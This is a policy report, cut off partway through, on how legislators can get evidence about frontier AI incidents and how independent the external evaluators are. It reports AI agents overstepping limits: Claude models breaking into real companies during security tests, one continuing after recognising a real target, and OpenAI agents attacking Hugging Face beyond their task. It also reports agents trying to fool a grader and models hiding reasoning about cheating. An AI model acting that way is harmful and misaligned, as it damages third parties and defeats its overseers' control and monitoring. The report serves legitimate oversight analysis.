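On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science, Space and Technology Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST. The signatories included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. NIST was then setting up the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which planned to fund outside research on AI safety, and the members doubted that the field was ready for the money.

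House Science Committee leaders wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by criticism from subject experts (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). Researchers also disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. The committee leaders wanted NIST to award funds transparently, hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and brief the committee on its process. They warned against rushing, because good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) described the main worry as money going to outside organisations that might not be open about their research.

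Some press coverage focused on RAND, a think tank that had taken money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, an unnamed AI policy professional asked how RAND could receive government money as well. An anonymous complaint is weak evidence of impropriety, and think tanks routinely take foundation money. But Open Philanthropy also funded Apollo and Redwood Research, so it was fair to ask how many of the likely recipients depended on the same donor.

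NIST said little in public. It told one reporter that it was "exploring options for a competitive process". According to a report republished by AIPressRoom, spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it "will respond through the appropriate channels". On 19 December NIST asked experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, but it may have planned this before the letter arrived.

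No written reply or account of a briefing appears to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the letter changed how NIST chose its partners. In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and research groups, including Apollo. Its broad membership meant NIST avoided having to favour a few organisations, but joining did not prove an organisation's scientific quality.

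The members' criticism still has some merit. Evaluators publish much of their work on their own websites, often after the developer has reviewed it but without formal review by independent scientists. Full peer review before publication would be too slow for some of this work. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face incident ten days after their last visit to OpenAI, whereas a journal could have taken many months. Outside experts could still review such reports afterwards, if they could see enough of the evidence.

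### Dependence on developers, donors and customers

External evaluators need a developer's consent for almost everything beyond testing a public product. METR's investigators at OpenAI admitted that concern about future invitations had affected some of their drafting. Irregular, a commercial security firm that tests unreleased models for leading developers, has even more to lose because those developers are its customers.

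The evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR accepts free model use but no payment. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo's history gives this view some support. At the end of 2024, it was still looking for long-term donors, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

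METR has had more success with donors. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, committed about $17 million to it. METR could therefore probably have paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of model use that OpenAI gave it in August 2026. But it could not have bought OpenAI's permission to look at the transcripts, which suggests that evaluators depend on developers more for permission than for money.

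Under its conflict-of-interest policy, Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It removes people from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. These are sensible rules, but Apollo enforces them itself. The published version also does not mention staff who hope to work for the developer later, or investors in Apollo who own shares in the developer.

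The question of investors became more important in January 2026, two months after Apollo published the policy, when Apollo left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first funding round, and nine other investors took part. Apollo named them all but did not say whether any of them held stakes in AI developers. Irregular has raised about $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI.

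Philanthropic funders can also have financial ties to a developer. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo for general support, after an earlier grant in 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the foundation's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this affected Apollo's findings, but a legislator who hears that an evaluator is "independently funded" should ask who the funders are.

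Apollo's sale of Watcher, its tool for monitoring AI agents, creates a less familiar conflict of interest. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, November 2026) sets out six claims about developers' own monitoring systems that Apollo thinks outside evaluators should test. Apollo could therefore end up grading the monitors of companies that might buy Watcher, which could give it a reason to grade harshly to help sell the product or generously to please a customer.

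Apollo Research said in January that it was building a separate product arm. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team with a research group and a product group that "feed into each other". This arrangement does little to separate selling monitors from judging them, though it may well produce better research, since Apollo learns from real use and has promised to publish its findings. Apollo also planned to open a Washington office in June 2026 to help develop policy, so it advises on rules that could increase demand for its services.

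People move easily between developers and evaluators because few others have the skills. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, once worked at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the institute that the House members had asked NIST about. Former employees know where a company's problems are likely to be, but they may also have friends or shares there, or hope to return. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* now includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods, which normally delay a move from one side to the other.

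A developer may even try to buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relayed a report that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly turned it down. It is now one of four organisations OpenAI has invited in to assess its models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

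Apollo Research proposes to remedy poor access by embedding evaluators in AI companies with the same access as employees, as Marius Hobbhahn recommended to the Senate. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which an outsider cannot judge from the model alone.

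Apollo Research thinks embedded evaluators could ease the conflict between secrecy and public accountability by examining sensitive material and publishing only their conclusions. Evaluators who worked with several developers could also pool their expertise on AI scheming, which a single company may have little commercial reason to develop. Apollo acknowledges that this would work only if such access became normal, rather than a one-off arrangement with one cooperative company.

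Publishing only an evaluator's conclusion would require the public and Congress to trust the evaluator much more than they do now. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove, with public reports of the results. It also warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

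In September 2026, leading developers promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first pilots with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. METR will be able to set its own priorities within one large training run. The terms of the Apollo and Transluce pilots appear in the passages Mowshowitz quoted from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

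| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Main question | Do models try to subvert efforts to align or control them or their successors? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception? |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
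| Other limits on publication | Facts learned from employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can it explain how the limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes |

Transluce disclosed that it takes no payment, but that OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff who will work there and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It also said its access was not comparable to an employee's, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the pilots fall short of what Sam Altman pledged on 12 September.

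The most serious restriction on Transluce concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. One such model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report, but it could not publish the result. A congressional committee might have to subpoena the full report, and would first need to know that it contained something worth reading.

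Within three weeks of the start of Apollo's pilot, its head of research, Alexander Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the work as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outside researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

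The disagreement may partly come from OpenAI's original promise of access to "selected" models, training checkpoints and data in the first stage, which didn't specify how much would be selected. Apollo's right to discuss its working conditions has at least proved useful, because legislators now know about the dispute months before any report is due. A committee could ask both sides for the written agreement.

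Even with better access, evaluators who spend months among a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions or dislike embarrassing them. People have long had the same worry about bank supervisors who work inside large banks. Most embedded evaluators also lack a bank supervisor's legal authority, so a developer can decline to renew an arrangement it regrets.

### The testing vendor in the Anthropic breaches

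An evaluator's mistakes can cause harm, as they did when Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic and Irregular have both confirmed that the models had internet access by mistake. Axios later added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) about Anthropic's misunderstanding with a testing partner.

In all three cases, the task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened instead:

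- Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It continued even after recognising that the system was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
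- An internal test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic wrote that neither company had known about the open connection until July. Either could have prevented the breaches by checking every route to the internet before the tests, or noticed them sooner by monitoring the logs as the tests ran. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

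Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on the fictional company. Irregular's staff normally check that an invented name does not match a real business, but they missed this one. Models from several customers, not only Anthropic, had attacked the site. Irregular said it had fixed the problem, had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems, and had set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also said it had delayed its statement until the relevant customers had commented publicly. The delay was considerate to the customers, but it meant that the public learned about a shared fault one company at a time.

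The two accounts are not fully consistent. Irregular traced "the issue" to a single test scenario, while Anthropic described a different scenario for each incident. Irregular may have meant only the one with the matching name. It also judged that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was so poorly protected. That is reasonable as a judgment of the models' hacking skill but much less convincing as a judgment of their behaviour, since Anthropic found that one model carried on after recognising a real target and another stopped.

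Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing that includes thousands of simulations. It estimated that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figures are similar, at six out of 141,006 runs. A quick manual check would almost certainly miss a problem this rare, which is a strong argument for automatic limits on where a test can connect. Developers are partly responsible for the short deadlines because they decide how long to leave for testing before a release.

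Evaluators hold dangerous material and have access to models without the usual safeguards, so their security deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's. Apollo says its information security follows recognised international standards and that it was working towards formal certification in late 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported its own incident involving an AI agent. METR's planned review of the Claude breaches could explain the models' behaviour, but it would not necessarily cover Irregular's network, staff or contract with Anthropic.

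No legislature appears to have held a hearing on the conduct of an external evaluator. Committees have invited evaluators as experts, and British MPs question their government's own institute. The House Democrats who wrote to Anthropic in August asked what Irregular had logged, but no committee seems to have called Irregular to testify.

### What witnesses must disclose

House rules require witnesses from outside government to file a disclosure with their written testimony. They must list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the hearing's subject that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in that subject. The House normally publishes the form no later than a day after the witness appears.

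The rule does not cover private money, which leaves a large gap for AI evaluators. Apollo Research has worked under contract to the UK institute to develop tests for deception. If Apollo testified in the House, it would probably have to disclose any recent payment for that work, but not a larger payment from OpenAI. METR would not have to list its donors or the value of the free computing power it receives.

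The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule, though a committee can ask for the same information. The hearing of 30 September 2026 shows why such disclosure might matter. Hobbhahn and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared as the heads of separate organisations, but in January Apollo Research had named Kokotajlo its first "mission director". Mission directors are board members who are meant to be independent of the company and its funders, and they can put its mission ahead of other considerations.

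This does not make either man's testimony less honest, and Kokotajlo had warned about AI long before he joined the board. But when both asked for outsiders to see more of what developers do, a senator could have wrongly thought that two unconnected experts agreed. In the House, Kokotajlo would have had to disclose his board position if he still held it.

### Questions for an evaluator

Researchers have already proposed much of what a committee needs. *Audit Cards* (2025) drew on 28 earlier works to recommend that evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes principles for government testers as well as private ones. Transluce plans to document its conditions at OpenAI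 using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A committee could get most of the same information by sending a witness these questions before the hearing:

1. What did the developer give you for this work, including free computing power, and what else do you sell to it or hope to sell?
2. Which of your donors, investors and directors have a financial interest in an AI developer? Has anyone who worked on the evaluation been employed by this one, or discussed a job there?
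3. What did you ask to see, and what did the developer refuse?
4. Who selected the data, and how did you check that it was complete?
5. What did the developer remove or ask you to change before publication? Could it have stopped you from publishing altogether?
6. Which findings did you establish yourselves, and which rest on the developer's word?
7. Who outside your organisation and the developer has checked your methods?
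8. Would you earn money from the policies you recommend?
9. Has one of your own tests ever reached a real system without permission? If so, how long did you take to notice, and whom did you tell?

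## Proposals to give legislators better evidence

An external evaluator can tell a committee only what the developer allowed the evaluator to learn. Four kinds of proposal would change this. Congress could use its existing powers more fully, create a committee for AI, set up an expert agency to investigate incidents, or require developers to give outside testers access.

### Fuller use of existing powers

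On 31 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the consumer group Public Citizen called for an immediate congressional investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). In September, the Brennan Center's Toh recommended that the government examine systemic failures, with the aim of meaningful regulation.

Both parts of Toh's advice would improve on the hearings so far. Members have mostly asked about a single attack, but it may be more useful to ask why safeguards failed at more than one company. OpenAI's staff missed several warnings, while Anthropic and Irregular overlooked a live internet connection for months. A committee that compared the two cases might find a common cause, such as test schedules that left no time to check the network. Aiming for regulation would also give the inquiry a clear legislative purpose,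 which the committee could cite if a company contested a subpoena.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is a good starting point for a committee deciding which records to demand. It borrows from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. For AI agents, it distinguishes system factors (how the developer trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors (flaws in how it understood its situation or made decisions). All three probably played a part in the Hugging Face incident.

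| Kind of cause | Example from the Hugging Face incident | Records a committee could demand |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Some training exercises rewarded agents for getting around restrictions | Training data, reward rules and design documents |
| Contextual factor | Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and agents could reach the internet | The full prompt, network settings, and lists of tools and permissions |
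| Cognitive error | Agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts | Complete agent transcripts, including the written reasoning |

METR and Redwood saw many of the transcripts, but their agreed scope excluded the training. A committee could subpoena the training records and then have its lawyers question the on-call staff who let the June test continue. It could hold the public hearing last, when members would know what to ask.

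Ezell and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on transcripts alone. They cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. A committee should therefore ask both what a model wrote and how the developer trained its reasoning.

Congressional committees had the power to subpoena throughout 2026, but none appears to have used it on a frontier developer over an agent incident. That may change in the next Congress. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats take control of both chambers, and of the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. The House Democrats whose questions OpenAI left unanswered in August could then ask their committee chairs to compel answers.

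Time and skill will probably be harder to find than legal authority. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into Nvidia, which may occupy many of the same investigators. Even if OpenAI handed over every transcript, congressional investigators would still have to read them, and the METR and Redwood investigators ran out of time with far fewer transcripts.

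### A dedicated committee

In *AI isn’t just standing by. It’s doing things — without guardrails* (2025), Representative Ted Lieu proposed that Congress address the staffing problem by turning a bipartisan House task force on AI into a select committee, a committee set up for a particular purpose and normally for a limited time. The select committee could put witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and employ a dedicated staff. Lieu had served on the task force, which published more than 80 recommendations in December 2024 but did not discuss general-purpose agents.

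Existing committees can do the first two, so the main gain would be the staff. With a large staff, the select committee on the attack of 6 January 2021 interviewed more than 1,000 people in about 18 months. An AI committee could hire security engineers and former evaluators and keep them for years. If it handled confidential material as strictly as the intelligence committees do, it might also persuade developers to show it evidence they would not publish, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

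A dedicated committee would also address the way Congress splits its work on AI among committees. In 2026 a disaster management subcommittee took evidence on rogue agents, a House cybersecurity subcommittee heard about AI-assisted hacking, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia about chips. According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), the main purpose of the bipartisan select committee that Senator Ben Ray Luján called for in September was coordination.

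The idea of a Senate select committee on AI became part of a leadership contest after the November elections, as Senate Democrats debated how to set up AI guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen was challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader. In a letter to both men dated 19 November, John Hickenlooper asked them to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with AI (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

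Van Hollen replied with a different plan. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority*, reported that he wanted a bipartisan joint committee, with members from both chambers, and stronger oversight by the existing committees. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made a similar case in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, where it focused on the danger of automated AI research and called the threat time-sensitive. A joint committee would spare companies from giving the same evidence twice and make it harder for them to tell the two chambers different things.

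None of these committees would automatically have subpoena power. The resolution that creates a select committee defines its powers, and in 2019 the House created a committee on the climate crisis without the power to issue subpoenas or approve bills. An AI committee with the same limits could employ experts but would still depend on developers to provide their logs voluntarily.

Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but supporters of a Senate or joint committee would need 60 votes to end debate if opponents filibuster the resolution to create it. A House select committee needs only a majority of the House, so Lieu's version would be the easiest to create. Hickenlooper argued that the committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", but presenting it as a party project may make Republican votes harder to win.

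In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to start by rebuilding the in-house technical staff it lost in 1995, when a Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. A board with equal numbers from each party supervised the office. The office's experts served any committee, so a new version would avoid much of the argument over committee jurisdiction. However, its major studies often took more than a year, and its job was to assess technologies, not to investigate companies.

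A committee put in charge of one technology may come to promote it. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had expert staff, broad authority over legislation, and a legal right to be kept fully informed by the government's atomic agency. It knew a great deal about nuclear power, but critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry, and Congress abolished it. The same could happen to an AI committee, particularly if its members had privileged access to developers. The best protection is probably Van Hollen's proposal to create a new committee and also strengthen existing ones, because members outside the new committee could still hold their own hearings and disagree with it.

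### An agency modelled on air-accident investigation

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They do not think Congress should have to find the technical facts itself. The body could compel documents and testimony, have its staff examine the AI systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena said that, as far as they knew, the only people to have examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent".

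The proposals are modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and records. The board can issue subpoenas, and it invites organisations with relevant knowledge, such as the airline and the manufacturer, to take part as "parties". The parties supply engineers to help establish the facts, but may not send lawyers. They can propose conclusions, but only the board decides the probable cause. It publishes the evidence and recommends changes.

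The NTSB can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and courts decide who pays damages. Federal law also bars using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although people who sue may use its investigators' factual reports. If the Attorney General concludes that an accident was probably a deliberate crime, the FBI leads the investigation. This separation is meant to encourage engineers to explain mistakes without worrying about how a jury would react.

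The National Transportation Safety Board can still be firm with companies. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, investigators asked Boeing for the names of the workers who might have removed it. Two months later, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not provided the names, and the company supplied them that day. The hearing helped because an investigator knew exactly what information was missing. Later that year, the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation after the company shared details with reporters. METR was in the opposite position at OpenAI, because the company could end its investigators' access and METR had no way to penalise the company.

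The model has already been tried in computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022, examined how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers got a crucial key. It privately told the board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to a House committee that June, members had the board's detailed findings, and Smith accepted responsibility for every problem in the board's report. No AI developer has yet faced a hearing prepared in this way.

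That board had no subpoena power, so it depended on voluntary cooperation. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. To avoid these weaknesses, an AI board would need a statute that sets out its powers and gives its members some protection.

Some of the NTSB's separation of fact-finding from blame would work well in AI investigations. Engineers at a developer would probably speak more openly about an ignored alert if their statements were not used directly in a damages claim. Agent transcripts could be protected like cockpit voice recordings, which the NTSB is barred from releasing, although it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. For OpenAI's logs, this would be better than publishing everything or nothing.

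Other parts would be harder to copy. Plane crashes are public, but a company may be the only one to know about an agent incident, so the agency would need a law requiring companies to report them. Aviation also has a regulator that can act on the NTSB's findings, while the United States has no equivalent for frontier AI. Intent would also be more disputed in AI investigations. A pilot rarely crashes on purpose, whereas OpenAI's agents recognised that their attack was outside their task and continued. Investigators would have to ask whether managers should have foreseen this, and a finding on that question would be close to assigning blame, even if the law didn't classify it that way.

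A rule like the NTSB's would exclude only the agency's conclusions from lawsuits. Victims could still use the underlying facts, question employees and demand documents, and they would have a better idea of what to ask for. That should ease any concern among victims that the agency would shield developers from liability just when Josh Hawley and others are trying to increase it. Speed is a more serious concern, because NTSB investigations commonly take a year or more and developers can replace their models within months. The NTSB partly solves this by publishing a preliminary report, usually within about 30 days, and by making urgent recommendations when it finds an immediate danger.

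Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations only after clear triggers, limit each one to the incident that triggered it, protect some confidential information, and give one agency priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once. These limits would make the proposal easier for developers to accept. However, an investigation limited to one incident might be as narrow as METR's at OpenAI. The NTSB avoids this problem by also conducting safety studies across many accidents. An AI agency would need the same freedom to examine the systemic failures Toh wants the government to investigate.

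### Laws that require access for evaluators

An investigating agency would mostly arrive after something had gone wrong, whereas mandatory testing would give legislators evidence from the start, without needing a developer's invitation. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote that audits of AI models "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. They considered the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward, but one whose scope the companies controlled. Van Hollen's plan also included mandatory independent evaluation.

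By early December, members of Congress had produced three substantial bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
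| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it | Before release, which needs government approval | Under a system the regulator sets up, without a general licence requirement |
| Who would need the results | The Commerce Department, as tester and regulator | The Commerce Department, to approve a release | The Commerce Department, to decide whether to block a model |
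| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised House bill |

None of the three has passed either chamber. The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from July. Restrepo (2026) suggested that month, in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The act appears to be the bill that six House members from both parties proposed days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to a news report on Rep. Lieu's official website, the members' bill would require independent security audits by auditors the Commerce Department has accredited.

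*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original bill, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three, because Maloy is a Republican. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will expire and have to be reintroduced.

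The SAFE AI Act would probably give Congress the most new information. It covers models that a company uses only internally. The MONITOR Act would license releases, so unless its tests also covered unreleased models, a company could learn a lot about a dangerous internal model before any outsider saw it. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies, with something close to the embedded access that Marius Hobbhahn recommended to the Senate. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

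Any of the bills would give a federal department evidence that private companies now hold. The department probably could not withhold that evidence from a committee merely because it contained trade secrets. Committee members could also compare developers more fairly than they can using the incidents that companies volunteered to METR.

The weakness is that Congress would depend on the Commerce Department for evidence about AI companies while investigating the department over its dealings with Nvidia, one of their main suppliers. A secretary who had approved a model would have little reason to publicise a test that later looked alarming. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring evaluators to send their results to the relevant committees and the department at the same time, with a secure process for dangerous details.

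Developers might use Ajeya Cotra's argument that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, and add that a legal requirement could produce a certificate that means little. This is a good argument against treating a passed audit as proof of safety, but a weaker one against giving evaluators access, because they need more evidence to develop better methods. Mandatory tests can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, so any bill that requires more of them should address Subramanyam's concern with containment.

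Illinois has moved faster than Congress. In July 2026 its governor signed a law that takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Annual audits would let legislators see whether a company had fixed a problem from the previous year, which a single hearing can't show. A congressional committee could ask developers for the same audits. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. But the first audits are more than a year away, and their value will depend heavily on how independent the auditors are from the companies they examine.

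The White House's SI Force has set a much earlier deadline, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company can meet that deadline without giving its auditor much to examine, and no federal statute appears to require the access that would make the audit useful. In January, committee members could still follow up on the deadline by requesting each developer's contract with its auditor. The contract should show what the auditor may see, what it may publish and whether existing arrangements, such as OpenAI's pilots with METR and Apollo, count towards the requirement.

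### Incident reports under state law

California and New York have laws that could give legislators an early official record of an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report an incident within 72 hours, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

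These reports would be most useful to a committee before a hearing. A company has to write its report within days, when it knows less and has had less time to settle on a favourable account. Members could compare the report with the company's later testimony and ask what changed. Starting in 2027, California's office must also produce an annual summary of incidents, which could begin to provide the counts that OpenAI and Anthropic did not give House Democrats. The summary will combine the reports and leave out company names, so it should help show how common incidents are but not which company has the most.

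The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to its legislature or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Congress could also ask the developer for a copy and issue a subpoena if the developer refused. California separately requires large developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A committee could use these summaries to check whether executives knew about a danger before it became public.

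California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a large gap. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, which leaves out the Hugging Face attack because nobody was injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to fool a grader might qualify, although OpenAI could argue that they did not show such a risk. Federal legislators could avoid this argument by requiring reports of any serious unauthorised access by an agent, whether or not anyone was hurt. In the meantime, a committee could ask OpenAI whether and when it filed a report with California about the July attack, and how it described the warnings from May and June.

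## What kinds of evidence hearings can and cannot produce

Mandatory testing and incident reports would give committees more evidence, but members would still have to judge how much each piece proves. At a hearing, an executive's sworn account of a decision and a forecaster's estimate of the next two years can sound equally authoritative. An investigator with the company's messages might show that the executive lied, but nobody could check the forecast that way.

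### Five kinds of evidence

The table sorts the evidence from the cases since 2023 into five kinds and puts the same four questions to each.

| Kind of evidence | Who observed it? | Who chose what they saw? | Can anyone repeat it? | What happens if it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn account of a decision | The witness, if he or she took part | Nobody, though the witness chooses what to tell | No, but colleagues and messages may confirm it | Possible prosecution for a deliberate lie |
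| Internal documents | Staff, at the time | The company, unless a subpoena forces a full search | Anyone with a copy can reread them | Possible prosecution for forging or destroying them |
| Evaluator's measurement | The evaluator's staff and software | Mostly the developer, through its access terms | Yes, with the same data or model | Damage to the evaluator's reputation |
| Expert forecast | Nobody yet | The forecaster | No | Very little |
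| Claim about how often incidents happen | Whoever found the incidents | Mostly the developer, by deciding where to look | Only with the full logs | Very little, since few people could disprove it |

Internal documents are usually the best evidence of a past decision, because the people who wrote them did not know how events would turn out. Messages from early July would show what OpenAI's staff understood when they approved restarting experiments on 7 July, two days after a security investigation began. An executive can help a committee interpret such messages. Without the messages, the committee may hear only "I don't recall", which was reportedly one of the most frequent answers Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave House members.

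An oath deters lies but doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which probably account for much of the wrong information about AI agents. Cotra wrote that she began the Hugging Face investigation with "a fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened. An oath at that point would not have corrected it. An oath is most useful when a witness knows the answer and has a reason to hide it, as an executive might when asked who approved a risky test.

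### The figure of about 700 attacking agents

Chris Painter of METR told senators on 30 September that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The figure went through five steps before it reached them:

1. **Collection.** OpenAI searched its records for test runs that mentioned the agents' message board. It found 1,074 transcripts from its internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the transcripts it had already supplied, the investigators had about 1,300.
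2. **Definition.** The investigators decided what counted as taking part. They included attacks on Hugging Face's systems and anything clearly instrumental to them, such as looking online for exposed credentials.
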